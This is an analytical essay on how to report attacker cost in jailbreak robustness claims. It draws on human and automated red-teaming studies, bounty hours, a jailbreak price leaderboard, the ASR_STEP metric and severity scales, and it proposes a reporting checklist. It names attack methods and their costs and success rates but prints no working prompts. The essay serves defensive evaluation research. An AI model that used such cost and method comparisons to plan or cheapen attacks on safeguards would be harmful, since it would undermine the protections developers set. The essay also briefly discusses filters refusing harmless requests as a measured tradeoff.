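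Leaving out failed attempts can distort the figures even more. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study by Scale AI, reports a test in which people tried to recover biosecurity knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model. The testers succeeded on 22 of 43 questions, and the average success took 20.5 minutes. But they worked for 240 hours in total, which is almost 11 hours per success, or 32 times the reported average. Some of that time may have gone into learning the biology, but an attacker without that training would have to spend it too.

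Successes can also go unreported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the company. Companies and researchers may disagree about whether a jailbreak worked. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 because some outputs had not come from that model and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

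### People against automated attacks in 2024

In the main part of the Scale AI study, people attacked four defended versions of Llama-3-8B with 240 requests from HarmBench. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request. A second person started afresh if the first had only partly succeeded, and another could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. At least six people worked on each defense. Most had tested three or more leading models before those models came out, so they brought a lot of experience that the 30 minutes don't include.

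| Defense | People | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Minutes per success, successes only | Minutes per success, with failures (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 | 42 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 | 29 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 | 27 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 | 17 |

(The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests. The last column assumes one full 30-minute attempt for every request that nobody broke.)

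According to the study's summary, people achieved success rates above 70% against defenses that had reported single-digit rates under automated attack. That is true of three of the four defenses, but not of RR. When Scale AI ran the six automated attacks itself, their combined success rate against DERTA was far above single digits and within 20 percentage points of the rate people achieved.

When failed attempts are counted, the estimated time per success is longer where the success rate is lower, and RR, the hardest to break, takes an attacker the most time. Scale AI's researchers observed that time per success did not follow the success rates, but their average left out the failures. By their measure, RR had the second-shortest time.

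The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, after removing many on sensitive subjects. These contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each, so a successful conversation needed few calls to the target model. Counting the abandoned conversations would raise the number of calls per success.

The study did not hold cost equal. People had half an hour and no limit on turns, and more than nine in ten of their successes took more than one turn. The automated attacks had a single turn and ran with default settings. Even at a wage of $25 an hour, the 42 minutes of human time per success on RR would cost as much as almost nine hours on a GPU rented at $2 an hour. The researchers warn that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and that a comparison at controlled cost may give different results.

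More computation might not have closed the gap on RR, a version of the circuit-breaker defense. Even the long GCG search by Beyer and colleagues succeeded on only 11% of requests against a model with that defense. Being able to hold a conversation probably helped people more than their larger budget did.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best-known figures for expert time. It comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and over seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

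Part of that increase comes from the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. The ten minutes covered finding and applying an already public weakness, not discovering it, while the seven hours included developing a new attack. The increase still matters for defense because many would-be attackers can only copy existing attacks.

The comparison covers only two unnamed models and one subject, which is among the most heavily defended. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that breaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says open models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

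Outsiders would probably take longer than the Institute's experts. OpenAI says it gave the experts prototypes of its safeguards, model versions without some of the guardrails, and a view of its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so that they could test one part at a time. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

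The time experts need to break a guarded model has not kept rising 40-fold every six months. The Decoder reports that in 2026 the Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. According to the security vendor Penligent, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

In contrast to those few hours, the developer, OpenAI, used over 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $1.4 million. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks that the Institute reported before launch, so the hours needed to find them don't measure how long it would take to break the released model.

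### What bounty hours measure

Bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to break their safeguards, and other large tests by people take many more hours. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, people spent over 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen for dangerous content, and only one attack fully succeeded. Anthropic later said that an outside bounty program for Claude Fable 5 had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.

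These totals add up the hours of many people, who may have repeated one another's failures, so they can't be compared directly with seven hours of one expert's time. If every hour had the same chance of success and a jailbreak took about 334 hours on average, testers would still find none in 1,000 hours about 5% of the time. Going 1,000 hours without a success therefore doesn't prove that a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find.

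Prize money is a poor measure of labor cost too. Participants who find nothing may earn nothing, and prizes in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues averaged less than $40 per participant. The prize for the one full success against Constitutional Classifiers would have had to be $92,500 for the attackers to average $25 an hour.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. They randomly combined these into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. All the combinations were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the target's responses, so the leaderboard measures resistance to reworded handwritten material, not to optimized attacks.

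They screened all 1,500 on a few requests. The promising ones then had to reach the 75% bar on 72 requests to count as universal for a field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average spending per jailbreak, random search | Estimated cost of finding one, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, except biology |
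| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, except biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two models broke for an average of under $300 per jailbreak, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The last column instead estimates the cost for an attacker who stops after confirming one jailbreak, and it counts near-duplicates as partly the same discovery. By that method, breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs slightly more than $300 even in its weakest field.

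The method can also change which field looks weakest. Cybersecurity was Grok 4.5's cheapest field by average spending, at $24, but by the other method it was the most expensive of the four fields in which the model was broken, at $206. Many of its cyber jailbreaks were probably variations on the same idea, or only just passed the test. The models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

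The judge's errors made the 75% bar harder to reach. In a check of 600 responses against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average and usually fall short.

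The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the expert-chosen attacks included ten that passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. But the judge may be part of the reason nobody found a cheap biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge is a less likely explanation for Claude and GPT, because the final human labels for a random sample of 200 responses from earlier versions of those two included no successful jailbreaks.

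### What "held" means

FAR.AI says that none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any field against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The $14,200 is a statistical limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would work. An attacker would then need at least 334 tries on average, though a lucky one could succeed much sooner.

The $14,200 figure looks too high for an efficient attacker. It is the same for every model and field without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker screens candidates first, yet screening reduces the number of tests for a hopeless candidate from 103 to eight. If $14,200 is right without screening, the formula used by Timm and colleagues gives a limit of about $1,100 with it. That is still well above the estimates for the fields where Grok and Gemini broke, so the ranking does not change.

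A model that withstood one set of tests can still be vulnerable to people who adapt their attacks. For example, the Institute's experts broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI had blocked those attacks by the time FAR.AI ran its tests, but Penligent reports that the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Prices also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol held up on the leaderboard despite its lower refusal rate, possibly because filters outside the model caught attacks that the model would have answered.

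### When does a person cost less than an automated attack?

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack had succeeded against two of the best-defended systems, costing about $330 for one and $210 for the other.

The next table converts human hours into dollars at two illustrative wages, $25 and $150 an hour. The higher wage is close to the roughly $139 an hour that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues spent on their expert testers. If a person needs $h$ hours and an automated attack costs $A$ dollars to run, the two cost the same at a wage of $A/h$. The last column uses the $330 attack.

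| Human effort | Hours | At $25 an hour | At $150 an hour | Wage at which the cost is $330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a public weakness | 1/6 | $4 | $25 | $1,980 |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity | 6 | $150 | $900 | $55 |
| The Institute's harder model, biology | 7 | $175 | $1,050 | $47 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, one full success | 3,700 | $92,500 | $555,000 | $0.09 |

A person who can copy a public trick costs less than the automated attack, whether paid $25 or $150 an hour. For a jailbreak that takes six or seven hours, the person costs less at $25 an hour but more at $150. These comparisons are rough because most of the human figures come from different systems than the automated figures do.

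The $330 also leaves out the months that the Institute spent developing the attack. Let $D$ be the hours of development, $w$ the hourly wage and $m$ the number of universal jailbreaks the attack eventually finds. The automated attack is then cheaper per jailbreak only if

$$A + \frac{wD}{m} < wh$$

Suppose developing the automated attack took 500 hours. If an expert needs seven hours per jailbreak and labor costs $150 an hour, the automated attack would have to find at least 105 jailbreaks to be cheaper. At $25 an hour it would never be cheaper, because it costs $330 per jailbreak even without development, compared with $175 for the expert. Few attackers would need 105 universal jailbreaks, since they can reuse each one.

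Copying the method would cost less than inventing it, but would still be expensive. The Institute says a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. If that means 120 hours of work at $150 an hour, the automated attack would break even after 25 jailbreaks.

The comparison looks very different for Constitutional Classifiers, where the 3,700 hours and the $330 were both spent attacking the same defense. Even with 500 hours of development added, the automated attack would cost about $12,800 at the low wage and $75,300 at the high one, roughly a seventh of the human total either way. An attacker would also risk a ban, from which the Institute's test accounts were exempt. The Institute says the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts.

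On weakly guarded models, skill saves queries but not much money. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one field, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. But an attacker who needs only one jailbreak can save at most the average cost of the random search, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. At $150 an hour, that would pay for 23 minutes of an expert's time on Grok and less than two hours on Gemini.

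## How should a claim of robustness report attacker cost?

A claim that a model is robust should state what the attackers spent, but researchers disagree about what a high cost shows. Nasr and colleagues judge a defense by whether a well-resourced attacker can break it at all, while Ehghaghi and colleagues judge it by whether breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain. Evaluators can mostly satisfy both standards by letting the attacker spend freely and recording every cost.

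### Does a high price make a model secure?

Nasr and colleagues write that they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They follow a convention of computer security, for which they cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs (1883), and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. A good result then reflects a strong defense rather than a weak attacker.

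They accept that security can rest on the difficulty of a computation, as it does in encryption. But they distinguish that level of difficulty from a few days of GPU time, and they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. By comparison, renting 100 GPUs for a day at $2 an hour each costs $4,800. A defense that took ten times as long to break would cost the attacker $48,000, which a company or a government could still afford.

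Their approach also reveals weaknesses that low-budget tests miss. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's ready-made attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but their own search broke both defenses at least 95% of the time. Participants in their contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A gradient-based attack broke RPO almost as often (96%) as reinforcement learning did, so RPO's failure didn't depend on choosing one particular method.

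The measured compute an attack needs can also drop without any change to the model. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for fewer steps and sampled more responses, which cut the compute it needed by up to a factor of 100.

Ehghaghi and colleagues cite the same 12 broken defenses but blame incomplete cost accounting, which treats every query as equally expensive. Real attackers have limited budgets, they argue, and choose attacks by return on investment. A defender should therefore try to raise the cost of the cheapest attack until it deters realistic attackers, rather than seek perfect robustness.

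Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke every system it tested. If the only standard were being unbreakable, all of them would fail, and a model that takes seven hours to break would look no better than one that takes ten minutes. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also expects jailbreaks to persist and wants developers to make them as difficult as possible.

### When would cost deter an attacker?

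The deterrence argument can be written as a condition. Let $V$ be what one success is worth to the attacker and $n$ the number of successes they want. Each available attack $a$ has a fixed cost $F_a$ and a marginal cost per success $c_a$. Attacking doesn't pay if

$$\min_{a}\left(\frac{F_a}{n}+c_a\right) > V$$

Suppose a film ending is worth 5 cents to the spoiler website from the earlier example. The handwritten prompt costs 10 cents per ending, even before counting the initial work, so it always loses money. The optimized prompt costs $500 at the start plus 2.5 cents per ending, so it breaks even after 20,000 endings. A developer who tested only the handwritten prompt would wrongly conclude that the website had no reason to attack.

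Even a developer who tested both prompts might miss the cheapest attack. If another writer spent $50 on a prompt that works half the time, the website could make money after 5,000 endings. Tests give only an upper limit on the lowest cost of an attack, but a claim of deterrence needs a lower limit. An evaluator who wants to support such a claim therefore has to search hard for cheap attacks, so even a supporter of cost accounting has a reason to leave the attacker's budget open.

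Testers also don't know $V$. Some attackers want money and will stop when they lose it, but someone who wants a weapon may pay far more than any market price for the information. Nasr and colleagues point out that people regularly post successful attacks on social media where automated attacks had failed, so some people persist. But these posts don't show how many others gave up because of the cost.

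Attackers can also switch to another model. FAR.AI makes this point in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, where two of the four models tested broke for under $300 each. Making the strongest model ten times more expensive to break matters only if the attacker needs help that the other models can't give. FAR.AI therefore launched its ranking with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists of defenses that some developers already use. If every developer adopted it, the cheapest model to break would become more expensive too.

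The two views support different claims, and neither supports a claim about attacks that nobody tried:

| Test result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| An adaptive attack succeeds with a large budget | The defense isn't robust against a well-resourced attacker | The defense is useless against everyone |
| The cheapest attack tested costs $500 per success | These attacks lose money if a success is worth less than $500 | No cheaper attack exists |
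| Every attack tested fails within 1,000 calls | These attacks rarely succeed within 1,000 calls | A longer or different attack would fail too |

An unqualified claim that a model is robust should meet the standard of Nasr and colleagues, while Ehghaghi and colleagues' standard suits a claim limited to a stated attacker, set of attacks and cost.

### Curves, thresholds and frontiers

Many published success rates cover only one attack budget. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a jailbreak breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. In November 2026, the rates for chemical misuse were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker uses the same measure for all 54 models, but a one-attempt rate doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed. With 50 attempts per request, attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra could succeed on anywhere from 1.4% to about 51%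 of requests, depending on how the successes are spread over requests.

A full curve of attack success against the attacker's budget removes that uncertainty. It also lets readers choose the budget that fits the attacker they worry about, so researchers should make it the main result wherever they have the data.

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize their curves by compute to 50% risk, which is easier to compare across models but unstable when an attack's success rate ends near 50%. On Tulu3-8B after supervised training, templates reached 50% success (plus or minus two percentage points) after ten steps, so the paper lists 52.4 TFLOPs. If the templates had ended at 49%, which is within that uncertainty, the entry would have been infinite. A 50% threshold is also too lenient where one success could do great harm. Reporting the compute needed to reach 5%, 20% and 50% success would show more of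 the curve with three numbers.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also report average efficiency, which they define as the area under the risk-compute curve divided by total compute. That formula gives a unitless average success rate between 0 and 1. But the paper reports values in risk per TFLOP, apparently because it divides by compute twice. On the Tulu3 base model, templates and GCG both broke almost every request at the first step, so both curves rise in a straight line to 100% and have an average height of 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by the compute used gives 0.054 per TFLOP for templates and 0.0084 for GCG, close to the paper's 0.0533 and 0.0084. Calculated this way, the measure depends heavily on total compute and isn't an average success rate.

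When several costs matter, researchers can report a Pareto frontier, as He and colleagues do for target calls and attacker calls. A developer could then claim, for example, that no attack tested reached 60% success with both fewer than ten target calls and fewer than ten attacker calls. Each added cost makes the frontier harder to read. An attack may also be on the frontier only because of one lucky run, so a frontier needs uncertainty ranges as much as a curve does.

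### The discounted success rate

The discounted score that Menon and Cheng proposed in October 2026, called ASR_STEP, is an average over all requests:

$$\mathrm{ASR_{STEP}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left\{0,\ S_i-c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

Here $m$ is the number of requests, and $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. As before, $K_i$ is the number of target calls after the first, and $N$ is the maximum number of those calls. The penalty size $c$ is 0.2 in the study.

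With that value the penalty is mild. A success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through the allowance scores $1 - 0.2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.95$, and one on the last call scores 0.8. Suppose one attack breaks 80% of requests on the first call, while another breaks every request but always needs all 100 extra calls. Both have an ASR_STEP of 80%. Menon and Cheng recommend also reporting the ordinary ASR. That would distinguish these two attacks (80% against 100%) but wouldn't show on which calls the successes came.

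The score also depends on the maximum number of calls allowed. A success after ten extra calls scores 0.95 if the maximum is 20 and 0.9997 if the maximum is 250. A researcher could make an attack look more efficient by allowing it more calls than it needs.

The discount leaves out most of GCG's internal work, because the score counts each iteration as one step however many candidates the search evaluates. With the original 512 candidates, 250 iterations would involve 128,000 candidate evaluations but count as at most 250 steps. Menon and Cheng used a faster version in which a smaller model screens the candidates, so their target model evaluated fewer. GCG ran all 250 iterations, but the score counts only those up to the suffix with the lowest loss. As a result, the discount was smaller for GCG than for PAIR despite GCG's much larger search. A successful GCG attack scored 0.84 to 0.85 on average,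 compared with 0.80 for a successful PAIR attack, which made about 20 calls.

The penalty overstates GCG's detection risk, since an attacker can run the iterations on a private copy of the model. It also understates GCG's computation by a factor of hundreds.

The choice of $c$ can decide which attack ranks higher. On Mistral-7B, PAIR succeeded on 31% of requests and PAP, which rewrites each request once in a persuasive style, on 25%. With $c = 0.2$, the discount lowers PAIR's score to 24.8% and leaves PAP's at 25%, so PAP ranks higher. PAIR would have ranked higher with any $c$ below about 0.194, and Menon and Cheng give no reason for choosing 0.2 over 0.19.

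Researchers who publish the full curve don't have to choose. If an attack stops at its first success and $c$ is at most 1, then

$$\mathrm{ASR_{STEP}}=\sum_{b=1}^{N+1}\left[1-c\left(\frac{b-1}{N}\right)^2\right]\big(\mathrm{ASR@}b-\mathrm{ASR@}(b-1)\big)$$

with ASR@0 equal to zero. The last bracket is the share of requests that first succeed on call $b$. Readers can calculate the score from the curve with any $c$ they like, or replace the discount with one based on a real risk of detection. They can't recover the curve from the score.

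### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Success rates count every success equally, although a jailbreak that reveals a textbook fact does less damage than one that helps an expert attack a power grid. Severity scales are meant to measure that difference.

The question became urgent in June 2026 when, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged jailbreak with a narrow use in cybersecurity led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. CNAS argued that month that the government needs a standing process to collect jailbreak reports, assess their severity and decide on a proportionate response.

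In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. It grades a jailbreak by the capabilities an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The system is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

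These criteria resemble those in a draft that Anthropic had released in July, when, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the company also made Fable 5 available worldwide again. The draft covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score four axes, two of which correspond closely to the fixed and marginal costs of an attack:

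| Axis | What reviewers ask | Connection with cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | What a success is worth |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks does it work on? | How many uses can share the fixed cost |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the known trick into a working attack? | Marginal human cost |
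| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the trick? | Fixed cost |

Reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example when the company has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop scoring and classify the jailbreak as informational, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0, even though the model behaves identically, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing. Discoverability can also change. A trick that took months of specialist work scores zero on that axis, but gets the full score once it is public.

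Adding the scores means that a jailbreak that helps experts a great deal but is hard to find could get the same total as a public one that helps only a little. Letting reviewers raise the level partly corrects this problem, but it relies on their judgment.

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, rates the attacker's effort more directly. Evaluators add up points for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment. The total gives the "attack potential" an attacker would need, in bands from basic to beyond high. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness and developing the attack, as well as carrying it out. A certificate can then state which class of attacker a product withstands.

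The standard's general method gives zero points for any time up to one day, so an attack on a language model that takes ten minutes would score the same on time as one that takes the seven hours the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed. The two attacks' total scores could still differ, because copying a public trick takes less expertise than inventing one. A scale for language models could keep the five factors but would need finer divisions below one day.

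A robustness claim that reports the attacker's cost of a success should also report how serious that success would be. Severity scales can rate this, but they can't replace a test of robustness because they rate jailbreaks that someone has already found. A model with no severe jailbreaks on record may just have had few testers.

### What a robustness claim should include

The table sets out a minimum that a small laboratory could meet and a fuller version for a large developer or a government institute.

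| Item | Minimum | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and access | Who attacks, what they want, and whether they see outputs, scores or weights | Separate tests for each level of access; the risk of detection and bans |
| Handcrafted baselines | A published set of templates | Skilled people who can hold a conversation with the model |
| Optimized baselines | One LLM-driven search | Several kinds of search, including the best current gradient-based one where access allows |
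| Repetition baseline | The plain request, repeated up to the same budget | Random variants of each handwritten text, to separate search from retrying |
| Adaptation | Whether anyone tuned the attacks to this model or defense, and for how many hours | Attackers who know the defense and have no fixed budget |
| Fixed cost | Hours and compute spent on preparation, or the source of a copied attack | Separate figures for inventing, copying and adapting |
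| Marginal cost | Target, attacker and judge calls per request, including failures | Also tokens, FLOPs, money, elapsed time and human hours |
| Success curve | ASR after 1, 10 and 100 target calls, with 95% intervals | The call on which each request first succeeded, over several independent runs |
| Judge | A hand check of 50 accepted and 50 rejected responses | Error rates for each attack and each model, from two reviewers |
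| Stopping rule | When a run ends, and how failed or missing runs count | The same, published before testing starts |
| Effect on ordinary users | The share of harmless requests that the model refuses | The same for different languages and professions |

The last item is needed because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, which would make it useless. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" for Fable 5, within which its filters block many harmless cybersecurity requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. This margin is larger than for earlier models. Attacker cost can rise because the margin is wider or because the filter is more accurate, and readers can tell which only if the developer reports both attacker cost and how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

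The minimum is affordable. For each of 100 requests, an evaluator repeats the plain request 100 times, sends eight templates and runs a search of up to 100 calls. That takes at most 20,800 target calls, or $208 if a response costs one cent, plus the attacker and judge calls. Checking 100 responses by hand at two minutes each takes about three hours and 20 minutes.

That hand check also allows a rough correction for one-response success rates. Let $A$ be the share of responses that the judge accepts, $p$ the share of accepted responses that are real successes, and $q$ the share of rejected responses that are real successes. The corrected rate is

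$$s = A\,p + (1-A)\,q$$

Suppose the judge accepts 20% of the responses, and reviewers check 50 accepted and 50 rejected ones. They find that 40 of the accepted responses are real successes and that the judge missed two successes among the rejected ones. The corrected rate is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.04$, or 19.2%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. When an attack gets many tries per request, reviewers should check the response that decided each request, because the judge has had many chances to make a mistake.

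A small laboratory that meets only the minimum can't claim much about determined attackers, and it should say so. A complete claim for the cinema's chatbot, with invented numbers, could be this short:

> On December 1, the developer tested version 3 of the chatbot with 100 requests for film endings. The simulated attackers were customers, who see only the chatbot's replies. Each attack stopped at the first success or when it ran out of tries. The strongest of three attacks was an LLM-driven search, which succeeded on 2% of requests after one call, 6% after ten and 12% after 100 (95% interval: 7% to 20%). It used 9,060 calls to the chatbot in all, or 755 per success. Setting it up from public code took one person two days. Nobody tuned the search to the chatbot, so an attacker who did might need fewer calls. Two reviewers confirmed all 12 successes.

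The claim includes a date and a version because the model and the attacks will change. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, plans to review its classification of jailbreaks periodically for the same reason.

MLCommons also wants attack code that outsiders can audit and rerun. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers' models don't train on them. Both concerns are reasonable. Researchers could publish the code that counts costs and the record of when each request succeeded, and give the prompts only to laboratories that want to repeat the test. Neither the costs nor the record of successes reveals how to carry out the attack.

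### Filling in the standard for one study

Menon and Cheng set out to make attack cost visible, so their study is a fair indication of what researchers who care about attack cost already report. They ran GCG, PAIR and PAP on three open 7-billion-parameter models, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench.

| Item | Reported | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and access | A user seeks harmful answers; the provider may detect repeated calls | Whether GCG runs on the provider's system or a private copy |
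| Handcrafted baselines | None; a language model writes PAP's prompts | Fixed templates and human testers |
| Optimized baselines | GCG with 250 iterations, PAIR with 20 | Newer searches |
| Repetition baseline | None | Repeated plain requests |
| Adaptation | Mostly default settings | Any tuning to the three models |
| Fixed cost | None | Hours of preparation |
| Marginal cost | Iteration limits; the GPU model | Attacker and judge calls, tokens, FLOPs and running time |
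| Success curve | ASR and ASR_STEP at one budget | Success at smaller budgets; intervals |
| Judge | One language model, with its full instructions | Any check against human labels |
| Stopping rule | Two different descriptions | Which one applies to the scores |
| Effect on ordinary users | None | Refusals of harmless requests |

The last row matters less here, because the study compares attacks and makes no claim for a defense. The missing stopping rule matters a lot. Menon and Cheng define an attack as ending when it succeeds or runs out of queries, but they write in their discussion that PAIR used all 20 iterations. If PAIR kept going after it had succeeded, the score penalizes it for calls that a real attacker wouldn't make. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR's ASR is 60% and its ASR_STEP is 48%. If every success had come on the third call and ended the run there, the ASR_STEP would have been 59.9%.

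Another comparison depends on how the study handles missing runs. PAP succeeded on 60.82% of requests to Zephyr, slightly more than PAIR, and Menon and Cheng single it out as more effective against that model. But they excluded requests for which PAP produced no text after repeated attempts. The percentage fits 59 successes out of 97, which would mean they left out three requests. If those three counted as failures, PAP's success rate would be 59% and PAIR would be ahead by one request.

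Neither order would mean much, because chance could easily produce differences of this size. Even PAIR's six-point lead over PAP on Mistral-7B has a 95% interval from about −6 to +18 points, if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples. Menon and Cheng ran each attack once per request and list repeated runs as future work.

The judge's instructions also don't define a score for a refusal, which is a safe response to a harmful request. They define 1 as an unsafe response to a harmful request and 0 as a safe response to a harmless one. The judge probably gave refusals a 0 anyway, but only a hand check could confirm it.

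Some of the missing information would be easy to add. PAIR produced about 6,000 responses in this study, 20 for each of 100 requests on three models. If the researchers kept these responses, they could judge each one and plot PAIR's full success curve without running another attack.
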